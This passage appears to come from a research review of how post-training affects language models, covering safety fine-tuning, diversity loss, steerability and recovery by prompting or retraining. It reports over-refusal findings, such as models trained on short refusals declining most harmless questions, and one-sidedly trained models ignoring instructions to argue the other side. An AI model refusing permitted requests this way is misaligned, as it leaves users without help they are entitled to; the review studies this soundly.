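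Huang and colleagues do not establish why short refusals lowered scores more. They suggest that training does less damage when the data resemble a model's own output, because the model that lost only 1 point was a relative of the one that wrote the SafeChain responses. Another possibility is that a thousand examples with hardly any reasoning teach a model to stop reasoning early. The study did not train a model on equally short answers to harmless questions, which would help separate the effect of refusing from that of brevity.

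In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations while developing a kind of safety training that uses fewer resources. The model writes its own training data. The researchers tell it that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then record its reasoning and reply. A separate safety classifier filters out unsafe responses. They add the model's normal answers to harmless requests, then fine-tune it on both sets without the extra instruction. The table compares this method with training on short refusals. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three tests, and the harmless questions are the safe ones from *XSTest*.

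| Model | Added training | Harmful answers | Harmless questions refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 62.6% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Short refusals | 30.7% | 83.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | ThinkSafe | 37.4% | 6.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 26.0% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Short refusals | 18.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | ThinkSafe | 5.6% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
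| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Short refusals | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

Short refusals lowered reasoning accuracy in two of these models but not in Qwen3 8B, and the losses were much smaller than the 31 points in the earlier study. Lee and colleagues used a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes less of the model, which may explain the difference. Over-refusal was the more consistent side effect. Huang and colleagues measured only harmful answers and reasoning, so they could not tell whether their model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

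ThinkSafe largely avoided both problems, though two features of the study may make its results look better than they should. The classifier that filtered its training data came from the same family as the one that judged the harmful answers. The training data also included harmless requests with normal answers, whereas the short-refusal data contained only refusals. Those harmless examples could explain much of the difference in over-refusal, regardless of who wrote the responses.

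The additional experiments are more informative about the cause. When the researchers removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept it in the harmless answers, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B and from 44.0% to 42.0% in Qwen3 0.6B. This supports the idea that refusals without reasoning cause some of the damage. The researchers suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt a model's reasoning, but they did not test this directly.

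The source of the data seems to matter even more. Training Qwen3 1.7B on data from a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its accuracy by 22.6 points, to about 42%. The DeepSeek model itself averaged 54%, so Qwen3 ended up less accurate than the model that produced its training data. This is good evidence for the conjecture about a model's own output, at least for small models.

ThinkSafe works only if the model can still recognise harm and refuse when told to. In these models, reasoning training appears to have shifted the default towards compliance without removing that ability. Lee and colleagues caution that their method may not work on a base model with no earlier safety training.

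### From refusing to redirecting

OpenAI used to train its models to refuse unsafe requests, but now trains them to help as much as its safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 in this way. Earlier models either answered a request or refused it, depending on whether they classified it as acceptable. With safe completions, the model can answer fully, give general information without dangerous detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives.

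The SFT stage teaches these three kinds of response, and the reinforcement learning stage scores each response for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose someone wants to know how car thieves operate. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. Working instructions would score 0 for safety and get no reward, however helpful they were. A broad overview of well-known methods might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, so the model would learn to prefer it. Explaining a refusal or suggesting a lawful alternative also counts as helpful.

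Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had another model rate the helpfulness of the responses that were safe from 1 to 4. The safe-completion model scored slightly higher on harmless and ambiguous prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones. It was also safer on ambiguous prompts and similarly safe on the others.

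Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and broadly agreed. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. A comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3 gave similar results, though those models differ in much more than their safety training.

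The large gain on malicious prompts should be read with the rating scale in mind. A flat refusal scores 1, general safety information 2, and concrete alternatives or a partial answer 3, so a model can gain a point or two without giving the information the user wanted. The training had replaced many flat refusals with explanations and redirection, which most reviewers preferred. It could also make a refusal feel more like a lecture, since one line may become several paragraphs of caution. The change extends beyond OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on refusals that give reasons and offer safer options.

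### Little evidence about tone

Refusal training could also contribute to the clinical tone of ordinary answers, because all of a model's answers share the same weights and caution could spread from refusals to poems. The short-refusal experiments show that a habit of refusing can spread to harmless questions, but a change of tone is much harder to detect than a refusal. ThinkSafe's accuracy scores don't show whether tone changed either, because a correct answer can be warm or cold.

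None of these studies measures tone in ordinary conversation. Yuan and colleagues come closest, comparing two models that differ only in their safety training, but they used only safety-related prompts and rated safety and helpfulness. Other parts of post-training, such as fine-tuning on text written by other models or rewarding the orderly answers that raters prefer, could produce a clinical tone even without refusal training. Complaints about the tone of a particular assistant, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, are therefore weak evidence about its refusal training.

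A direct test would need three models that differ only in refusal training: one with none, one trained to refuse flatly and one trained to give safe completions. Researchers could ask each for sleep advice, a condolence letter and a poem, and have readers judge the tone without knowing which model wrote what. If the model without refusal training sounded just as clinical as the others, refusal training would not be the cause of that tone.

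## Prompting experiments: what can be recovered without retraining

The studies above mostly measure what models do by default. To test whether a missing behaviour is still available, researchers can keep the weights fixed and change the prompt. They have done this in two directions, each of which tests something different.

### Imitation in two directions

Some researchers prompt a base model to answer like a chat model. If this works, the base model could already do what the chat model does, so post-training added little. Others prompt a chat model to do what its base model did. Only success in this second kind of experiment shows that little was lost.

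The first result doesn't show whether post-training removed any abilities, because it tests only how well the base model can imitate the chat model. Given a few rhymed poems as examples, a base model could perfectly imitate a chat model that writes only rhymed verse, even if post-training had removed the chat model's ability to write free verse.

Lake and colleagues argue that if a natural-language prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say the model has it. If a prompt fails to evoke a capacity, the model may still have it, because the prompt may be a bad one.

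### Making a base model answer like an assistant

The best-known prompt for the first direction is URIAL, from Lin and colleagues' *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. As Lake and colleagues reproduce it, the prompt opens with instructions to be helpful, honest, well structured and engaging, and with permission to decline some controversial topics. Three hand-picked questions with human-written answers follow. One question is how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the writer sympathises, declines and suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. The user's question comes last, and the base model continues the pattern.

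This prompt, which contains three worked examples and a page of instructions, raised the Llama 2 base model's depth ratings in the comparison of answers above. It also raised GPT-4's helpfulness ratings. On the contested questions they rose from 2.21 to 4.00, compared with 4.78 for Llama 2 Chat. On the open-ended requests they rose from 3.08 to 4.34, compared with 4.94 for Llama 2 Chat. The prompt therefore closed more than two thirds of the gap with Llama 2 Chat on both sets.

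The prompt also made the base model's answers to the same question more alike. On the open-ended requests, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than halfway to the chat model's 0.34. On the contested questions it rose from 0.17 to 0.23, about a third of the way to the chat model's 0.36. Longer answers tend to share more words, which may explain some of the increase. But the prompt changed no weights, so part of an assistant's sameness seems to come from simply answering as an assistant. This fits the experiments by Fortier and colleagues, in which an assistant-like opening made base models repeat the same metaphors.

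Lake and colleagues then tried to imitate a particular chat model. They replaced the human-written answers in the examples with the chat model's own, and chose example questions that resembled the test question. In the version that gave the base model the most help, they also added short summaries of the answers, including one of the chat model's answer to the test question. They drew five answers from the base model and kept the one that shared the most words with the chat model's answer.

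On the open-ended requests, the overlap was 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 between two of the chat model's own answers. On the contested questions, it was 0.31, compared with 0.36 between two of the chat model's answers. GPT-4 also rated the resemblance for 30 prompts from each set, from 0 for little match to 2 for a match in both content and format. The average was 1.73 on the open-ended requests and 1.40 on the contested questions, where the base model departed from the expected style more often.

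The comparison favours the base model because it compares the best of that model's five attempts with the chat model's average. The summary also gave the base model the rough content of its answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the base model can produce the chat model's style and format, but weaker evidence that it would produce the same content without the summary. Lake and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters and acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently.

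None of this bears on loss. Their coverage test, described earlier, does address it, but only for information in answers to questions.

### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, attributes part of mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text and proposes a prompt to counter it. A system prompt tells the chat model to give five responses to each request, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random, either from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, stays the same.

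Their reasoning starts from a model that always gives the most typical response to a prompt. In the earlier example, a base model told four coffee jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time. Asked for a joke, a fully collapsed chat model always tells the most common one. Asked for four jokes, it gives a typical list of four, and picking one at random gives each joke a 25% chance. Asked for four jokes with their probabilities, it might label them 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and picking a joke with those probabilities would restore the base model's proportions.

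Zhang and colleagues prove that an answer listing several responses with their probabilities could encode the base model's distribution, but the proof assumes that the model states the right probabilities. They support this assumption with an experiment in which they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged ten trials. The averages closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12), whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, though, and a model could also estimate these frequencies from general knowledge of which states are prominent.

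The main tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 responses per prompt. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek R1. Asking for five responses with their probabilities made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, by embedding distance, as asking for one response at a time. The increase cannot easily be explained by models avoiding repetition within a list, because only 60 of the 435 pairs among 30 responses come from the same list. The average over all pairs therefore mostly reflects differences between lists.

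The examples show that the new prompt can make the model's output much more varied. When asked directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", the model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes from her partner's bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song. When asked directly for a joke about cars, it gave the same pun about a fork in the road five times, but with the new prompt it gave five different jokes.

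The style changed much less than the subject. In the samples about rockets and grief, most of the poems rhyme whichever prompt was used, and the new stories are as polished and solemn as the old ones. The prompt asked only for different responses, so these samples don't show whether the models could have written plainly or in free verse. But someone who finds an assistant's tone clinical might get five different stories and still find the tone clinical.

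### Quality, and the value of the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. On poems, the basic version of their prompt scored about as well as other methods. It lowered quality somewhat compared with direct requests, especially in smaller models. Two more elaborate versions, one that has the model reason first and one that spreads the requests over several turns, raised quality in the larger models. On questions with many correct answers, nearly all the answers remained correct. The method takes more computation, since a user who wants one story has to generate five.

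It is less clear how much the probabilities themselves contribute. Human raters scored pairs of responses for diversity, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For comparison, the study included a prompt that only asked for several responses.

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
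| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list produced more than 90% of the improvement for jokes, about a third for poems, and almost none for stories, so the probabilities seem to matter more for longer writing.

An independent test found no consistent benefit from verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many correct answers and measured the share of those answers they gave. It left verbalized sampling out of its main experiments because the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. The table shows the share found when each model could give up to 100 answers.

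| Model | Prompt | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | The study's own request for all answers | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B | System prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | The study's own request for all answers | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

The last entry for each model comes from the original verbalized sampling prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o gave 15 percentage points fewer of the answers than it did with the study's plain request. Adding probabilities also helped the small Llama model more than GPT-4o, although Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models benefit more. Their finding came mainly from creative writing, where there is no fixed list of answers.

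When asked plainly for all the answers, both models gave more than 90% of them. Many answers that a model rarely gives to a single question are therefore easy to obtain, so which prompt works best matters little for deciding whether anything is lost.

### How much of the base model's variety returns

Measuring how much diversity a prompt recovers requires a comparison with the base model, not just with direct requests. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in one experiment, on poems from the Tülu 3 70B checkpoints. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30% throughout post-training. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained about 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests.

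DPO therefore halved the variety of the default poems but hardly affected the variety the model could produce when asked. This is some of the clearest evidence that preference training can change how a model writes by default without removing its ability to write differently. The drop from 45% to about 30% had already happened after SFT, and the prompt did not reverse it.

The 66.8% figure comes from one model and one task, although the paper's list of contributions presents it as a general result for creative writing. It is also a ratio of two scores, so it doesn't show that two thirds of the base model's kinds of poem were recovered. A chat model could reach the same score with poems unlike any that its base would write. Some of the missing third may not be worth recovering, because embedding distance counts off-topic or broken text as variety.

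Prompting for variety can be useful even when it doesn't fully recover the lost diversity. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each prompting method, then fine-tuned small models on the problems and on solutions written by another model. Average accuracy was 30.6% when problems were requested one at a time, below the 32.8% baseline, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

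### A gap that remained under every prompt tried

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, May 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compares base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and a judge model labelled every story with one word for each of eight features, such as the main character's name, location, genre and imagery.

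The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each feature and averaged the results. If every story took place in a forest, the entropy for location would be zero, and it would rise as the stories spread over more places. This measure captures choices a reader might notice, but it doesn't measure sentence style.

The experiments used three methods to prompt the instruction-tuned models: a direct request, a request to brainstorm ideas before writing, and a request for 2, 8 or 32 stories in one conversation, all different from one another. Asking for several stories increased variety the most, but the instruction-tuned models remained substantially less varied than their base models under all three methods.

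The contrast grew with model size, as larger base models wrote more varied stories and larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. The exception was Llama, whose variety stayed roughly constant when it was asked for several stories at once. An earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, had reported the same decline in larger instruction-tuned models for direct requests. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. In their own training runs, models that fitted the data better wrote less varied stories, and more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

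They conclude that no prompt could fully reverse the collapse. Their results don't quite support this, since they tried only three methods. They did not test verbalized sampling, give the models examples of unusual stories, or ask for the particular settings and genres that had become rare. A general request for variety was not enough, so the missing stories could be either harder to reach or lost.

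Their proposed remedy suggests that how a model starts its answer can matter a great deal. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage describing its topic, location, characters and similar features. During fine-tuning, they also put tags before the answers, but excluded almost all the tag text from the training signal so that the model would keep the varied tags it had learned in pretraining. The finished model writes tags first, then an answer that matches them.

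At 2.5 billion parameters, the standard base model scored 8.56 for story variety, an ordinary SFT model 6.88 and the tagged model 8.30. Tagging closed about 85% of the gap between the ordinary SFT model and the base model. The tagged model averaged 62.3% on nine standard benchmarks, and the ordinary SFT model 62.4%. But when the tagged model answered without writing tags first, its variety score fell to 7.01, close to that of ordinary SFT. Its weights were the same with or without tags, so a low score under one way of sampling doesn't show that the weights have lost the variety.

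A developer cannot get the full benefit of this method by adding it to an existing chat model. When the researchers used tags only in fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. The largest model they trained was far smaller than most commercial assistants.

### Randomness, creativity and varied populations

Springer and colleagues also cite two earlier papers that found post-trained models at a disadvantage. The first is West and Potts (2025), *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*. In the second, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found that alignment reduces the range of concepts across a population of responses. This matters to researchers who use a model to stand in for many people, because if every simulated person gives the average answer, the average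 may be right but the minority answers will be missing.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether prompting can restore such a range. They used real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. They had a chat model play the person being persuaded, with a description of the real participant as its persona, and compared the simulated donations with the real ones from 200 conversations.

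With direct requests, the donations did not follow the human pattern well, even though the model had a persona for each participant. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several possible replies, brought the donations closer and recovered part of the variation between people. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on real conversations, and DeepSeek R1 came closer than the fine-tuned model to the median human donation. The models still used more complex language than the human participants.

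Lake and colleagues cite two similar results. Hayati and colleagues (2023) found that language models produced diverse opinions when prompted to do so. Lahoti and colleagues (2023) found that post-trained models gave biased lists of people and cities, but that prompting could reduce the bias. In both cases, the models could produce a wider range of answers than they gave by default.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

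The verbalized sampling and annotations papers disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues mostly measure improvement over direct requests, whereas Springer and colleagues measure the remaining distance from the base model. A prompt can double a chat model's variety and still leave it well below the base model's, as happened with the Tülu poems. When they compared chat models with base models, both studies found that prompting restored some but not all of the variety.

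Their findings on size are also compatible. Zhang and colleagues found that their prompts increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Springer and colleagues found that larger instruction-tuned models were less varied to begin with, and mostly remained so. A larger model could start out less varied, gain more from a good prompt and still be less varied than a smaller one.

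Plain lists recovered nearly all the answers to simple questions but left a large gap in stories, perhaps because stories are harder to enumerate. A model can go through the US states one by one because there are few of them and the ones already named are easy to identify. Nobody can list all the stories that begin "Once upon a time", and a prompt for more variety doesn't specify what should vary, so the model may change the hero's name but keep the same kind of plot.

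The base model is also an awkward standard for measuring variety in stories. Springer and colleagues note that many base-model outputs are low in quality or off topic, but the label for an incoherent story still adds to the entropy. Measuring all variety will therefore tend to show a larger loss than measuring only useful information, as Lake and colleagues did in their coverage test.

The percentages are harder to compare because the studies used different sampling temperatures. Lake and colleagues used 0.5, while Springer and colleagues used 1.0 by default. Zhang and colleagues tried six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on poems and found that their prompt balanced variety and quality better than direct requests or plain lists did. Temperature therefore doesn't explain their result, but it can change the size of a gap between two models.

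Whether prompting recovers diversity depends on what counts as recovery. A chat model that names all 50 states when asked for a list has recovered every answer, even if it says "California" each time someone asks for just one. But this doesn't help someone who wants variety without having to ask for it. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a new way to diversify samples, says that existing methods rarely let users steer a model to produce diversity on demand. Verbalized sampling partly does this, because lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased diversity, but the user has to know the technique.

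The most direct test of loss would reverse the imitation experiment by Lake et al. A researcher would take good poems or stories from a base model, give the chat model similar examples and a short summary of each target, and check how closely it could match them. The chat model would get the same help the base model had, including several attempts. Zhang et al. and Springer et al. compared overall diversity, so neither study shows whether a chat model can still produce the kinds of writing that disappeared from its default answers.

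## Retraining experiments: when instructions stop working, and what restores them

When prompts fail to bring out a behaviour, a little further training can help show whether the model has lost it. A model that recovers the behaviour quickly probably still had most of what it needed. Dierking and colleagues ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement, checked whether the models could still take the other side when told to, and then tried to restore that ability.

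### Training a model to take one side

The experiment used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of each model towards each side, for twelve runs per model. They set aside all the questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

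Each model took three tests. In the default test, the model answers the question with no hint about which side to take. In the steering test, the prompt includes a principle, such as putting personal autonomy first, and an instruction to answer by it even if the model would otherwise recommend something else. In the recognition test, the model gets the same principle, question and answers, but only has to pick the answer that fits the principle. A model passes the steering or recognition test on a question only if it gets both sides right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with SFT, averaged over the twelve runs.

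| Held-out questions | Untrained | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

With SFT, the models chose the trained side by default on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Llama's steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates and to below 1% by the end of training. By then, it gave the trained side's answer to almost every question, even when explicitly told to give the other one. The results were almost the same for questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

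The DPO runs show that training can set a strong default while keeping most of the model's steerability. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β. With β at 2, the model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions, but with β at 0.05, it did so on fewer than 25%.

In the RLHF experiments, the researchers also varied how much the simulated raters agreed. Under the weakest KL penalty, a 75–25 split produced a default of 93% for the majority's side, about the same as with unanimous raters (92%). Even a 55–45 split produced 70%. The RLHF formula predicts this amplification of majorities.

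The effect of RLHF on steering is harder to interpret. In free-form answers, models trained with a stronger KL penalty were less steerable than those trained with a weak one, the opposite of what one would expect. This may be because the penalty covered only the balance between the two listed answers, so the rest of the model's behaviour could drift. With β at 0.1, the trained models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, compared with 91 to 95% for the untrained model.

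### "Cannot" or "will not"

When a model fails to take the other side, Dierking and colleagues use the recognition test to classify the failure. They call it a "won't" failure if the model recognises which answer fits each side but still doesn't follow the instruction, and a "can't" failure if it fails the recognition test too. Most of the steering failures were "can't" failures, and recognition often declined at about the same rate as steerability.

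The models may have been able to tell the answers apart. Random guessing would get both sides right on a quarter of the questions, but the trained Llama models managed only 11%, so they must often have given the same answer to both descriptions. A model that has learned to always pick the trained side's answer to such questions will fail the recognition test even if it can distinguish the two sides.

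The free-form results also show that the trained models had not lost all grasp of the view they were trained against, since they could still argue for it weakly. The researchers removed the answer options, asked the models to argue for a given side in a few sentences, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 is full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. When told to take the side opposed by training, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 4.89 after 1,314 updates. The later answers still leaned towards the requested side on average, although the same models followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions.

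A second dataset raises doubts about the recognition test. It contains Pew Research Center survey questions to which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before any one-sided training, Llama followed both instructions on 46% of these questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%. So on at least 33% of the questions, it followed both instructions despite failing the test meant to show whether it could. One-sided training then lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%.

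Distinguishing "cannot" from "will not" is still useful, because the two need different remedies. But a test of whether a model cannot do something should be less similar to the task on which the model has just learned a fixed response.

### What a little retraining restored

To restore recognition, Dierking and colleagues trained the final one-sided Llama models further, on recognition questions alone. They paired each question with each side's principle in turn, so a model that ignored the principle and always chose its favoured answer would be right only half the time.

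After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions. The training contained no instructions to take a side. By the end, the models still took their trained side by default on at least 92% of questions in ten of the twelve runs. That share fell to 74% in one run and to 35% in another, where the model had been trained towards short-term thinking.

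This is the clearest case in the literature of post-training harming more than a model's default behavior. If told to choose between two options by the other side's principles, one of these models would have chosen wrong almost every time. Its arguments for that side, in its own words, would also have been weaker on average than the untrained model's. Yet the quick recovery suggests that the models largely kept the ability and that it had become harder to elicit.

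The researchers acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so part of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. Similar wording is a weaker explanation for the recovery in the free-form answers, where the average score over both instructions fell from 6.28 to 5.85 and then rose to 6.63. But after recognition tuning only 87% of these answers were usable, and in one run only 21% were.

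The experiment also ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with a different random seed. Seven of the twelve restored models put less than 20% of their probability on the two answer letters, although the five that put at least half of it there also averaged 95% steerability. The most important limit is that the training only pushed models in one direction on two-option questions. A commercial assistant learns from many kinds of request, including requests to argue a case it would not choose, which may protect its steerability. The results show what one-sided training can do, but the experiment did not measure what has happened to any released model.

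Dierking and colleagues also tried to prevent a narrow default from forming. In their method, the developer specifies a mix of stances, a language model judges the stance of each answer, and training penalises departures from the mix. The distance from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in another, while a reward on another dimension still shifted the model's default on that dimension as intended. They leave open whether models trained this way stay steerable.

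### Steering released models

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared released chat models with their base models on a broader kind of steerability, the ability to adjust to new information in the prompt. For example, the prompt might show one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. The tests used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and covered more than 90 tasks, including opinions, poems in a given form and draws from a random distribution.

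In 76 accuracy comparisons, the instruction-tuned model was significantly worse than its base model in 35 and significantly better in 7. On eight ordinary capability tests, it was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. The instruction-tuned models could still use examples in a prompt to draw on what they had already learned, but they were often worse than the base models at using examples to depart from what they would otherwise predict.

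Much of the damage from instruction tuning is overconfidence. On questions from the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after instruction tuning, but its loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The chat model guessed the person's answer almost as well as the base model did, but it gave far too little probability to the other answers. This matters a great deal to someone simulating a population, but hardly at all to someone who wants one good guess.

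Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is a form of SFT. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs, such as one person's ratings, in random order. The model learns to predict every output from those before it. Since many outputs could come next, it does best by giving each a realistic probability. The standard version starts from the base model, so its success is little evidence of what a chat model has kept. But the researchers also applied the same training to the instruction-tuned models, which does test recovery. The table averages over the three model families, on tasks from sources not in the training data.

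| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | Base, then Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the target distribution (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Different valid answers in 100 attempts, from a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 33.4 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers, with three examples as well | 44.2 | 20.7 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
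| Relative loss on free text (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

One pass through about 39,000 training sequences brought the chat models back to the base models' level or beyond on three of these four measures. On free text, a gap of about 5% remained. The chat models also ended slightly behind base models that had received the same training. Instruction tuning may have done small but lasting damage, or a little more training might have closed this gap.

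The outputs in these tests are mostly short, and the variety measures count different answers without assessing their prose. The results therefore support the claim that a chat model can recover range and calibration, but provide little evidence about whether it can regain a base model's voice.

### Training on one author at a time

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) describe an experiment on voice. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same brief, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and details of what the passage should contain.

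The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the models to write the excerpts from the descriptions. They left the original passages the writers had been asked to emulate out of the training data.

The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which one the model wrote. The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. An odds ratio of 8.16 for style among the expert readers means they chose the model's excerpt 74% of the time. The table converts the other ratios to percentages in the same way.

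| Readers | Judgement | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The expert readers had strongly preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the human writing, by a modest margin for quality and a large one for style. The general readers had already liked the prompted models' prose, though they agreed with each other very little.

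The AI-text detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it never misclassified a human excerpt. Among the expert readers, cliché density explained about 16% of the link between detectability and dislike before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards.

Prompting with twenty examples and a careful description failed to move these assistants away from a style that experts disliked, but fine-tuning succeeded. That style is therefore not a permanent property of a post-trained model. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned excerpts came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30.

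The experiment also did not include a base model, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o's base model could have imitated these authors from a prompt alone. Prompted assistants might imitate an author's style poorly because post-training took away some of their ability, or because the task is hard for any model given only a prompt.

### Restored, or taught again?

In all these recoveries, the retraining may have taught the ability anew. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that SFT on good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced on its own. If so, a model could lose an ability completely, relearn it from the new data and appear to have had it all along.

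The objection is strongest against the single-author experiment, where each model was trained on everything its author had published. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no link between the amount of training text and readers' preferences. This might mean that training only had to bring out a style the model could already produce. But judging by its cost, even the smallest training run covered nearly 900,000 tokens, which could be enough to teach a style.

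On the political survey questions, recognition tuning raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%, well above the untrained model's 13% and 46%. Restoring a lost ability would only have returned the models to the untrained level, so the tuning also taught them something, or at least brought out more than they had shown before.

One control is to give the same training to a model that never had the ability. If that model needs much more data to reach the same level, the retrained model must have kept something useful. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models until they had almost stopped producing stories with a twist, then trained them on such stories again. These models relearned the skill from fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended with a lower loss.

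The size of this advantage varies widely. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compared small models that once had a skill with models that had never been taught it. The models without the earlier training needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the same level in chess, and 4 to 11 times as many for closing rings in a chemical notation. For subject–verb agreement in English, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so in some cases the earlier training gave no advantage. Fast relearning is therefore good evidence that something survived, but slow relearning doesn't show as clearly that the skill was lost entirely.

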